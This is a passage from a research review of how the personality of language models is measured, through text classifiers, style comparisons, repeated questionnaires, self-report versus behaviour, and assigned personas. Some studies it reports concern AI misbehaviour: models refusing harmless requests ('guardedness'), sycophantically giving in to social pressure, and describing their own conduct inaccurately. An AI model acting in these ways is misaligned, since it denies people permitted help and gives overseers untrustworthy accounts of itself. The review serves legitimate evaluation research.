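| Everyday topics | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The 2024 study compared only news posts with replies on other topics. In this example, those two scores differ by 0.6 and fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. In the full table, topic accounts for 0.5 of the difference and form (post or reply) for 0.1.

The people's scores would show whether such a change is unusual:

extra change = (model's replies − model's posts) − (people's replies − people's posts)

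If people's scores go from −0.2 in news posts to −0.7 in replies on everyday topics, they change by −0.5. The model's score changes by −0.6, which is only slightly more, an extra change of −0.6 − (−0.5) = −0.1. Comparing only the letters would make the difference look much larger, because the people stay at I while the model switches from E to I.

Comparing scores also removes any constant effect of machine style. If a model's writing habits add 0.5 to its extraversion score in every text, the scores for its posts and replies both rise by 0.5, and the difference between them stays the same. With letters, the extra 0.5 could put the model close to the cutoff, where a small change can flip the label.

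For this experiment, each person would have to write 200 texts, because Song and colleagues' classifier needs 50 for each label. With a classifier that scores single texts, ten for each label might be enough. Each person would then write 40, which would take two hours at three minutes per tweet.

People who write for assigned tasks also don't choose their own subjects or audience. To measure this effect, researchers could collect tweets the same people wrote freely, reduce each one to a plain statement of its content, and have the models write tweets from these statements. *LEX-EC* (2026), a method for checking how language models infer personality from text, includes two other useful controls. It varies the length of the text and masks the content to see whether any signs of personality remain.

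Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025), in *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, came close to a matched design. They used more than 2,000 essays in which students had written down whatever came to mind. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, received the first half of each essay and continued it for 24 sentences in the same style. The match was not exact because a Big Five classifier compared these continuations with the first halves of the students' essays, not the second halves.

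Agreeableness scores varied widely, averaging 0.80 for people, 0.30 for Llama and 0.96 for DeepSeek's final text. When the prompt also described the student's personality, DeepSeek's first attempt scored 0.96 for extraversion and 0.31 for agreeableness. After the model had reasoned about the task, its extraversion score fell to 0.32 and its agreeableness score rose to 0.96.

Every set of machine texts had either very high extraversion with low agreeableness or the reverse. The classifier seems to be flipping between two patterns rather than measuring personality. Dzhubaeva and colleagues advise caution about the shift, partly because the classifier could handle only short chunks of text and they hadn't checked whether averaging the chunks was sound. Matching the tasks doesn't help much if the classifier is this unstable.

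### Six models and Reddit users answering the same posts

Sotto Porat and Rabinovich matched the material by having models answer the same posts as Reddit users, drawn from 175 forums. They kept human comments of 100 to 300 words and asked the models for the same number of comments on each post, within the same length range. The classifier calculates its trait scores from an embedding of each comment.

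The table shows the average agreeableness scores at a temperature of 0; the averages at 0.7 were almost the same. It also gives the gap between each model and people on three traits, in standard deviations. Each gap is the difference in average scores divided by the typical spread of the two groups' comments.

| Writer | Agreeableness, average | Agreeableness, gap | Openness, gap | Neuroticism, gap |
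|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.309 | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.330 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.354 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.376 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.395 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.400 | +1.2 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.416 | +1.4 | +0.8 | −0.7 |

The models differ a lot in how far their scores are from people's. If the scores follow bell curves, a random comment by Llama 3.3 scores as more agreeable than a random human comment about 84 percent of the time. For Claude, the figure is only 59 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if there were no difference. With thousands of comments per model, even tiny gaps can be statistically significant.

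For most of the models, the gap between human and machine text is about as large for openness as for neuroticism, or larger. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich nevertheless describe openness as generally comparable and emphasise the differences in agreeableness and neuroticism. They advise against interpreting the conscientiousness scores, which were higher for all six models, because this trait is hard to infer from text.

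Because the prompt asked each model to write as several different users, the scores describe a group of invented users. The models' scores were slightly more spread out than people's. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich suggest that the models' training data covers a wider range of personalities than Reddit does, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for variety.

Even so, the users Llama invented were on average much more agreeable than real ones, although the prompt asked for variety and didn't mention agreeableness. This tendency, whatever its cause, extends to characters other than the usual Assistant.

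The task still differed somewhat between people and models. People choose which posts to answer, often because they have been through something similar, whereas a model has to make up the experience. In its reply about memory loss, for example, Llama mentioned a car accident it had supposedly had a few years earlier. One model, Mixtral, also wrote shorter comments, averaging 76 words compared with 156 for people.

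### Differences in style

People and models write differently even on the same topic. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with 200 texts that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote on the same topics. They collected the ChatGPT texts in November 2023, the same month as Song and colleagues' news and tweets.

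Dentella and colleagues counted 27 common function words, such as "the", "of" and "not", which reveal little about a text's subject. They then used a statistical method to find groups of these words whose frequencies rise and fall together. These patterns clearly separated ChatGPT's texts from people's. ChatGPT also used more nouns and fewer adverbs, pronouns and past-tense verbs than people did. Its 50 most frequent words included 18 content words, such as "ethical" and "education", compared with two in people's texts.

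ChatGPT's style also changed less between essays and encyclopedia entries than people's did. With one set of prompts, its essays and entries were indistinguishable on the strongest pattern, and with another they differed less than the human texts did. This seems to contradict the claim that models change more than people from one task to another. However, the human essays and entries had different authors, so the comparison doesn't show how much any one person adapts.

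Text from newer models still differs from human text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models on five kinds of text, and none matched the human mix of linguistic features, even when given up to three human examples. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), models from 2025 used less varied grammar and vocabulary than both older models and human news writers.

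On social media, many of the differences are emotional. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models reply to messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

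The description hardly helped the models pass as human. Examples of the user's earlier replies and related posts by the same user did help, but even with the best methods the classifier correctly told human and machine replies apart 70 to 80 percent of the time. Toxicity was among the best clues on all three platforms, and human and machine replies also differed in their use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism. A personality classifier could easily treat such differences as signs of agreeableness or neuroticism.

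*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) tested whether classifiers trained on human text also work on machine text. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote English tweets expressing assigned emotions and Arabic texts expressing assigned Big Five traits. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Emotion, English | Personality, Arabic |
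|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| People | Models | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Models | People | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Models | Models | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The emotion classifier nearly stopped working when it moved from human to machine text. The models did express emotions consistently, because a classifier trained on their tweets reached 0.77, but they expressed them differently from people. For example, people's angry tweets scored 1 for positive tone on a scale of about 100, while GPT-4o's scored 93. (Alsadhan reports only a selection of these tone scores, so this case may be extreme.)

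Part of the drop may come from the models' instructions not to name the emotion or use synonyms for it, a rule the human writers didn't have. A classifier that had learned to rely on words like "sad" would fail on the models' tweets for that reason alone. Relying on such words is another form of label leakage.

The personality classifier did slightly better on machine text than on human text. This is weak evidence that personality scores carry over from people to models, because the classifier performed poorly on human text. The models may also have expressed their assigned traits in a stereotyped way that is easier to recognise.

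### How style can change a score

If a classifier treats a kind opening as a sign of the feeling type (F), a model that opens most of its replies this way will look like an F. The rule may be reasonable for people, who differ in how often they write this way, but a model may have picked up the habit in training. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich found that quite a few of their models' comments began with phrases such as "I'm so sorry to hear that you're feeling this way".

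Commands could have a similar effect on extraversion. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) hypothesizes that models trained on text with many commands, such as technical documentation, write more assertively, and that classifiers score this as extraversion. Tweets about the news often tell readers to share something or stay tuned, which may have contributed to the E in Llama 2's posts. Grammar might matter too, since models rarely make grammatical mistakes and MBTIBench's guidelines for human readers counted conventional grammar as a sign of judging. But grammar can't be decisive, because the comments by two of the Llama 2 models got a P.

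The most direct way to test these explanations is to change the style of a text while keeping its author and content. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Gemini rewrite 2,348 essays by students who had taken a Big Five questionnaire. One prompt asked the models to improve the grammar and syntax, and the other asked them to rephrase the text. The models also rewrote texts by people whose age, politics or other attributes were known. Classifiers trained on the original texts did slightly worse on the rewritten ones, but significant drops were infrequent.

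This is evidence against the idea that style alone determines the scores. If the rewriting had made nearly every student seem agreeable, the classifiers would have given most of them the same label and done much worse. But a rewritten essay still contains the student's experiences and opinions, whereas a model writing its own tweet also supplies much of the content.

Rewriting makes people's texts more alike. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. It also strengthened the patterns associated with some author characteristics and weakened those associated with others.

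Researchers could apply the same test to Llama 2's posts and comments by paraphrasing both in one plain style and scoring them again. If the labels still differed, the difference would more likely come from the content. Alsadhan found that much of the typical machine style is easy to remove. A detector recognised 95 percent of the models' original English texts, but only 34 percent after a paraphrasing tool rewrote them.

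### Is style part of a persona?

Style may be part of what a personality score should measure, rather than a source of error. Readers judge a writer's character partly by style, and someone who answers every question kindly comes across as kind, however they acquired the habit. On this view, a classifier that responds to kind openings has measured something real about the model.

Models keep some habits of style across users and tasks. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a model wrote drafts from different participants' notes, and drafts for the same participant were no more alike in style than drafts for different participants. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating particular people, but each model's reviews still formed a distinct group. Those by GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the furthest from human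 writing.

The training that turns a model into an assistant also seems to shape its style. Pagan and colleagues found that text from models without this training was generally harder to tell from human writing. If the training produces both the Assistant's character and its style, it makes little sense to count the character as the persona and discard the style as noise.

However, a steady style doesn't necessarily distinguish one model from another. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes "stylistic attractors", patterns that most or all models tend towards. If every model opens with sympathy, the habit is some evidence of how companies train assistants but tells us little about any particular model.

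An assistant's writing style can also suggest a different personality from its behaviour. Suppose someone asks two assistants to approve a budget that contains a serious mistake. One warmly thanks them for their work, explains the mistake and declines. The other writes "Approved." A text classifier would probably rate the first assistant as more agreeable, even though only the second agreed to the request.

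A model's style is therefore good evidence of how it will come across in future, but weaker evidence of what it will do. Sotto Porat and Rabinovich leave open whether their scores reflect properties of the models or only regularities in the models' style. They also ran a gender classifier on the same comments, and it attributed 74 percent of Mixtral's and 66 percent of people's to women. Mixtral has no gender, so this result can only mean that its comments resemble what the classifier learned to recognise as women's writing. Llama's high agreeableness score likewise shows that its comments resemble those of agreeable people. Researchers would have to observe its behaviour to find out whether it also acts like them.

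## Repeated questionnaires and their match with behaviour

Most researchers use personality questionnaires instead of scoring free text. Questionnaires are easy to repeat, so they offer a second way to look for a stable persona. For this to work, a model's answers must stay the same when the questions change in ways that shouldn't matter, and they must match what the model does elsewhere.

### Stable or unstable, depending on what changes

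Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models' answers stay the same. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave models a 44-statement Big Five questionnaire and a 27-statement test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They presented the statements one at a time in 250 random orders and kept the earlier questions and answers in the conversation.

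Even at temperature 0, which minimises chance variation, a model's answers to the same statement varied with the order. The standard deviation was above 0.3 points on the five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, and smaller models generally varied more. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3.

Several changes that might have made the answers steadier mostly did not. Models that reasoned before answering varied more, possibly because their justifications differed each time. Rewording the statements to suit language models, for instance by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference. Keeping the conversation history made 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters more variable but four larger ones less variable.

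The result for the four larger models is weaker than it looks. Tosato and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but the test they used can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 for four observations, so they must have counted several measurements per model as separate observations.

Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found high reliability. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, five times each in English and Chinese. For most models, the answers correlated highly from one round to the next. Classifiers trained on four rounds identified the model from its answers in the fifth 81 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on the other were right at most 78 percent of the time from English to Chinese and 73 percent from Chinese to English.

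The two teams varied different things:

| | Tosato and colleagues | Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions and answers | kept in most tests | never shown |
| Order of statements | 250 random orders | fixed |
| Wording of statements | original and 100 paraphrases | original, in two languages |
| Temperature | 0, or 0.6 in the reasoning tests | each provider's default |
| Invalid answer | whole run discarded | up to five attempts |

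Much of the disagreement comes from whether the model could see the conversation history. Shao and colleagues sent each statement as a separate request, so the model never saw its earlier answers and the order of the statements couldn't affect its responses. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling the statements matters only when the history is kept, so their result shows that earlier questions and answers influence later ones. Shao and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't contradict it.

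Shao and colleagues' procedure also removed some instability. If a model refused or gave an unusable answer, they asked again, up to four more times. About 13 percent of answers overall, and nearly 38 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's, were still missing after that. They calculated one of their reliability measures only from items the model had answered in all five rounds. The instructions also told the models to answer from their "usual stable tendencies", which may have encouraged consistent answers.

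The teams also measured stability differently, and the same answers can look stable on one measure and unstable on the other. Suppose a model's average answers have a standard deviation of 1 point across statements, and its answers to the same statement have a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs. The expected correlation between two runs is then 1 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. Tosato and colleagues would report the standard deviation of 0.3, and Shao and colleagues would report high reliability.

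A third study shows that results depend heavily on the questions asked. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every question 30 times at a temperature of 1, in a new conversation each time. The models' profiles hardly changed between runs, with correlations of at least .965.

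Sixty of the questions described a situation and offered four responses instead of asking for a rating. The models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same habits (average correlation −.07). A model's answers to one question can thus be almost perfectly repeatable without matching its answers to a different question about the same habit.

### Answers that don't depend on the statement

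Answers may also repeat because of response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the statement says. The base models that answered "very accurate" to every statement in 2023 were an extreme case. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from this bias.

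Their test compares answers to statements that count towards a trait, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with answers to those that count against it, such as "I keep my cool". Let F be the average answer to the first kind of statement and R the average answer to the second, on a scale from 1 to 5:

trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A worrier who averages 4 on the first kind and 2 on the second gets a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A model that averages 4 on both gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

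Across many respondents, real differences in neuroticism make F and R correlate negatively, while differences in bias make them correlate positively. Meyer and colleagues used a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire to compare 20,993 people with 56 models trained to follow instructions. The correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 for people and from +.61 to +.81 for models.

Under their assumptions, bias accounts for a share (1 + r) / 2 of the variation between respondents, where r is the correlation. For neuroticism, r was −.82 for people and +.68 for models, so bias accounts for 9 percent of the variation between people and 84 percent between models. Across all five traits, the shares are 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

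Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. If every statement counts towards the trait, a model that always answers 4 seems perfectly consistent. Meyer and colleagues added 24 tests of risk-taking, some of them behavioural tasks, and compared how consistent the models' answers were on each. Consistency fell as the share of items that counted against the trait rose (r = −.95). It was high on tests with few or no such items and close to zero on tests where they made up about half. The correlation for people was only −.41.

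Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias isn't simply a habit of saying yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a tendency to answer "no" whether this meant agreeing or disagreeing.

These figures describe differences within a particular group of models, most of which were fairly small. Forty-six of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Five of those gave the same answer to every statement, but leaving them out didn't change the overall result. The ten commercial models showed less bias, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias was about the same as a typical person's. With only ten commercial models, it is hard to say how much of the difference among them comes from bias.

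Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Personality Without Persons?*. They selected the Big Five questionnaire whose statements best suited language models and gave it to 244 models from 49 families. They examined how much of the variation in answers came from differences between models, and whether the answers grouped into the same five traits as people's do.

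Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. A model that scored high on one of these four was almost certain to score high on the other three, which is not true of people. The five scores therefore contain much less information than they seem to.

Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggest that training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. This differs from the response bias Meyer and colleagues describe, because the desirable answer depends on a statement's content. Both effects can occur together. If training pushes most models towards the same agreeable, conscientious profile, few trait differences remain between them, and any response bias makes up a larger share of the remaining differences in scores.

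The 3 percent is also compatible with Shao and colleagues' success in telling models apart. A small difference between models is enough to identify one if its answers vary even less between repeats, and the classifiers could use the pattern across 157 items instead of five trait scores.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A self-description would still be useful if it predicted what a model does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models and four tasks. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to social pressure), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias (stereotyped associations between groups and qualities).

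Before each task, the models answered either Big Five statements or questions about their behaviour in that task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the game. The task questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts people's actions from their intentions and attitudes. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 conditions, which differed in temperature, random seed, system prompt and the policy the questions described. They checked whether a model's behaviour changed along with its answers.

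| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was .40, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and actions. But the questions may have influenced the behaviour, because a model that has just answered questions about playing carefully still has them in its context, where they can act as an instruction to play carefully.

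In separate conversations, which remove this influence, the link for sycophancy disappeared. The models' answers about sycophancy were still fairly similar in the two settings (r = .59), but their behaviour was not (r = −.02). Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall.

The correlation for implicit bias is negative because models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, since people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But anyone relying on the models' self-descriptions would have predicted the opposite result.

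Big Five scores predicted almost nothing in either setting. This is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it seems, because each correlation compares one model with itself under different configurations. If a model's extraversion score hardly changes with the temperature or the random seed, it can't predict changes in that model's behaviour, even if more extraverted models behave differently from less extraverted ones.

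Contreras compared models with each other. The 25 models wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) also rated the replies, but none rated replies from its own developer's models. The ratings covered the five traits that Contreras had found in the models' self-descriptions. "Responsiveness" roughly means being a good, engaged assistant, and "guardedness" means being cautious and quick to refuse.

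| Trait | Self-description and people's ratings | Self-description and models' ratings | People's and models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and rating models agreed fairly well about the replies, so the replies did differ visibly between models. The models' self-descriptions hardly reflected these differences. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Noise in the human ratings can't explain correlations this low, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow values of .55 to .78.

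Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but the 95 percent interval runs from −.18 to .70. Models that called themselves wordy also didn't write clearly longer replies (r = .12). The 20 requests may have given the models too little opportunity to show some traits.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, by Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), suggests why self-descriptions are consistent with each other but not with other text. The team gave eight open models two Big Five questionnaires. They also calculated how likely each model was to answer real user questions with replies that people with a given trait had identified with in earlier research.

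The two questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of .77. Rankings from the replies correlated only .26 with one questionnaire and .11 with the other. Correlations for individual models ranged from −.80 to .90, partly because a ranking of five traits is coarse. People's questionnaire profiles did help predict which replies they identified with, so the two methods can be related.

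Song, Choi and colleagues found that it is easy to recognise which trait a questionnaire statement measures. A model can give matching answers to "is talkative" and "is outgoing" because it has learned that the two belong together. When the researchers rewrote the statements to make the trait less obvious, the answers became less consistent.

Other research has found similar gaps. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested models for sexism, racism and moral views. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. *Stable Personas* (2026) describes long conversations in which models played assigned characters. The models' self-reports hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns, but observers' ratings of the more pronounced characters fell.

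### When a language model does the rating

Contreras's results also show that external evaluation can mislead when all the raters are language models. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated .53 with the rating models' scores but only .18 with people's scores. A researcher who had used only the models' scores would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

One possible explanation is that models learn a similar idea of a good assistant in training and use it both to describe themselves and to rate others. Adjusting for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the replies didn't remove the link. Checking that several rating models agree wouldn't reveal the problem, since they may all share the same idea.

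The evidence for this is still thin. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of .042 before any correction for the number of traits. If Contreras had made the same comparison for all five traits, a simple correction would raise the p-value to .21. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

In Nagao and colleagues' study, Gemini rated GPT-5.2's conversations and o3-mini provided the check, but agreement between two language models doesn't show that people would give the same ratings. Having people rate even part of the text would help, because people and models can react to different things. In Contreras's study, for example, word count correlated much more strongly with the models' verbosity ratings (r = .87) than with people's (r = .44).

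### Evidence for lasting differences between models

The strongest evidence that models do have lasting individual differences comes from a study that used no questionnaires. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or masculine a word seems. Each model rated the words five times at a temperature of 1, for about 75 million ratings in total. Wulff also worked on the study of response bias, and the new design separates such a bias from more specific differences.

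A model that rates every word a point more masculine than other models do has a response bias. If it consistently rates "engineer" as more masculine than the others do but "nurse" as less masculine, the difference depends on the word. These word-dependent differences made up 16.9 percent of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for how pleasant a word is to 34 percent for its association with gender. Chance alone would have produced less than 0.04 percent.

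A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models. Response bias or random noise can't easily explain this pattern. But all five ratings of a word came from the same prompt, and Kriegmair and Wulff don't know whether the differences between models would persist in a conversation or affect behaviour.

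The weak link between self-description and behaviour also looks less unusual when compared with results for people. Kocielnik and colleagues report that correlations between people's broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20. Contreras's average of .09 is lower, but people's questionnaires also matched their Facebook posts only modestly in Peters and Matz's study.

The questionnaires may also be part of the problem. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no lasting dispositions, since statements such as "I like to go to parties" may not suit models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a possible improvement, in which the model chooses between two equally desirable statements about different traits. In tests with nine models, this format reduced socially desirable answers compared with ordinary rating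 scales, and the scores still reflected the personas the researchers had assigned.

A better questionnaire would still have to predict behaviour, and so would the word ratings. Researchers could, for instance, choose two models that consistently give different excitement ratings to words like "gamble" and "bet", and test whether the models also give different advice about a risky investment. They would have to collect the ratings and the advice in separate conversations to avoid the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues describe.

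## Tests in which the model is given a known personality

In the celebrity check, the true personality types weren't known, but researchers can assign a personality to a model. They tell the model to write as a person with that personality, give the text to a scorer that hasn't seen the instruction, and compare the scores with the assigned personality. If the two match, the model can express a personality in writing and the scorer can detect it. If they don't, either the model or the scorer may have failed.

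### Status updates by 2,250 invented people

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues ran a very large test of this kind in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

The researchers described each invented person in two parts. The first part was a list of adjectives that set a single Big Five trait to one of nine levels. For the lowest level of openness, the list begins "I'm extremely unintelligent, extremely unanalytical, extremely unreflective". The second part was a few everyday facts, such as that the person likes gardening and baking pies. The researchers combined five traits, nine levels and 50 sets of facts to get 2,250 people.

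The largest model from each of four families then wrote Facebook status updates as each person, on subjects such as work, family and romantic life. The target was 100 updates per person for Flan-PaLM 540B (225,000 in total) and 500 per person for each of the other three models (1.125 million per model). A research tool called Apply Magic Sauce, which predicts personality from text, scored the updates. The table shows the rank correlations between the assigned levels and the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the people in exactly the assigned order.

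| Assigned trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .76 | .85 | .84 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .77 | .79 | .84 | .89 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .72 | .77 | .81 |
| Neuroticism | .72 | .77 | .77 | .74 |
| Openness | .47 | .76 | .84 | .82 |
| Average | .68 | .78 | .81 | .82 |

The models also answered a 300-item questionnaire as each person. The questionnaire scores had an average correlation of .67 with the scores from the updates, compared with .38 for people in earlier research. Serapio-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the questionnaire accurately measures the personality a model shows in other tasks.

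This comparison favours the models. The invented people were spread evenly from one extreme of a trait to the other, whereas most real people are near the middle, and a wider spread raises a correlation. If a text score correlates .38 with a trait in an ordinary group, it would correlate about .67 in a group whose traits varied 2.2 times as much, even if the tool and the writing were no better. The model also had the same adjectives in its prompt for both tasks, so its answers and its updates could agree even if it had no personality of its own.

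The model may also have repeated the adjectives in its updates. The researchers expected the status update format to discourage this, but their prompt didn't forbid it. Forbidding it doesn't always work either. In *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Big Five personalities and asked for personal stories that didn't mention those personalities. About 97 percent of GPT-3.5's stories and 32 percent of GPT-4's mentioned them anyway.

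Some of the published updates are caricatures. Flan-PaLM's least agreeable person repeatedly writes "I hate people", and its most neurotic one worries about drowning in the bath. The researchers picked the examples with the highest scores, so most updates are probably less extreme. They also noticed that people low in openness expressed conservative political views, and suggest that bias in the training data may cause such links. A simpler explanation is that the prompt for low openness included the words "extremely socially conservative".

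The writing test varied only one trait at a time, which is easier than simulating a full personality. When the researchers set all five traits at once and gave the questionnaire, most models' scores followed the prompt less closely. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average gap between scores for "extremely low" and "extremely high" was 2.52 points for GPT-4o, 1.33 for Llama 2 70B, 1.25 for the 13B model and 0.70 for the 7B model. Song and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on these three Llama 2 models, which had trouble keeping to a detailed persona even when the prompt described it explicitly.

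### Life stories from real people's profiles

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, replaced the invented people with 290 real ones. These people had filled in a 60-item questionnaire on the six HEXACO traits, along with tests of trust, social anxiety and other characteristics. The procedure had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 turned one person's questionnaire answers into a description of about 1,000 words. It also received some facts about the person's life and appearance.
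2. GPT-4.1 read the description and played the person in a life-story interview with 24 questions, which produced about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and scored the person on the 60 questionnaire items.

The recovered scores correlated with the people's own scores at .750 on average, ranging from .682 for conscientiousness to .825 for extraversion. Wigler and colleagues compare this with a study in which 416 people took a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. The median correlation between the two sittings was .887, which the researchers call the human ceiling. The models' average correlation was 85 percent of that.

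That isn't really a ceiling, though, because people who retake a questionnaire can't see their earlier answers. Claude Opus had all 60 answers, and a program that copied them would have scored 1. The .750 measures how much information about the answers survived two rewrites. When Claude Sonnet scored the descriptions directly, the correlation was .882, so some information was already missing before the interview began.

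The result held across ten writer models and scorers from three companies. Average correlations ranged from about .64 for Hermes 4 405B to .74 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best scorer but one of the weakest writers, at .65.

These figures are much higher than those for text written by people. Wigler and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which scores from people's own words correlated with their questionnaire scores at between .37 and .53. They warn against a direct comparison, because a model that has just read a personality description writes to express it, while people usually write for other reasons.

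### Whether writer and scorer share a stereotype

Suppose language models associate conscientiousness with colour-coded calendars. One model plays a conscientious person and mentions its colour-coded calendar, and another reads this and gives a high score for conscientiousness. The score matches the assigned personality even if real conscientious people have no such habit. The two models could easily share many such associations because they learned from much the same English text.

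Wigler and colleagues ran several checks on the recovered scores:

- **Biographical clues.** A scorer might guess someone's personality from their job or age. The researchers removed such facts from the descriptions and had models match each story to the right description out of five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.
- **Copied questionnaire items.** In about 2.3 million words of stories, no sentence had more than 70 percent of its words in common with an item.
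- **Memorised data.** The scorers might have seen the participants' data in training. OLMo, an open model whose training data doesn't include them, still recovered the profiles with a correlation of .611.

These checks make some simple explanations less likely, but none rules out a shared stereotype. The models that matched stories to descriptions would have used the same stereotypes as the writer, and OLMo could have learned them from other text. The search for copied items also misses paraphrases such as "Parties always made me nervous", which has only one word in common with "I feel shy at parties".

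Two scorers from different companies made almost the same systematic errors, with a correlation of .994 between their error patterns, which suggests that they rely on similar assumptions. Wigler and colleagues attribute the match to similarities in training but acknowledge that they can't fully rule out shared biases.

A stronger test compares the models' stories with the behaviour of real people who have the same profiles. The researchers had recordings of 248 of the participants in three-minute conversations. Models rated the stories and the conversations on ten features, such as warmth, humour and vulnerability. The correlations between the story based on a person's profile and that person's conversations were positive for all ten features but small, from .08 to .27. The paper reports nine of them as significant, but only five meet its own threshold, adjusted for ten tests.

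Even these small correlations may be too high, because the biographical facts in the descriptions came from transcripts of the people's conversations. If someone talked about an illness, for example, it could make both the conversation and the invented life story seem vulnerable, regardless of how the person answered the questionnaire.

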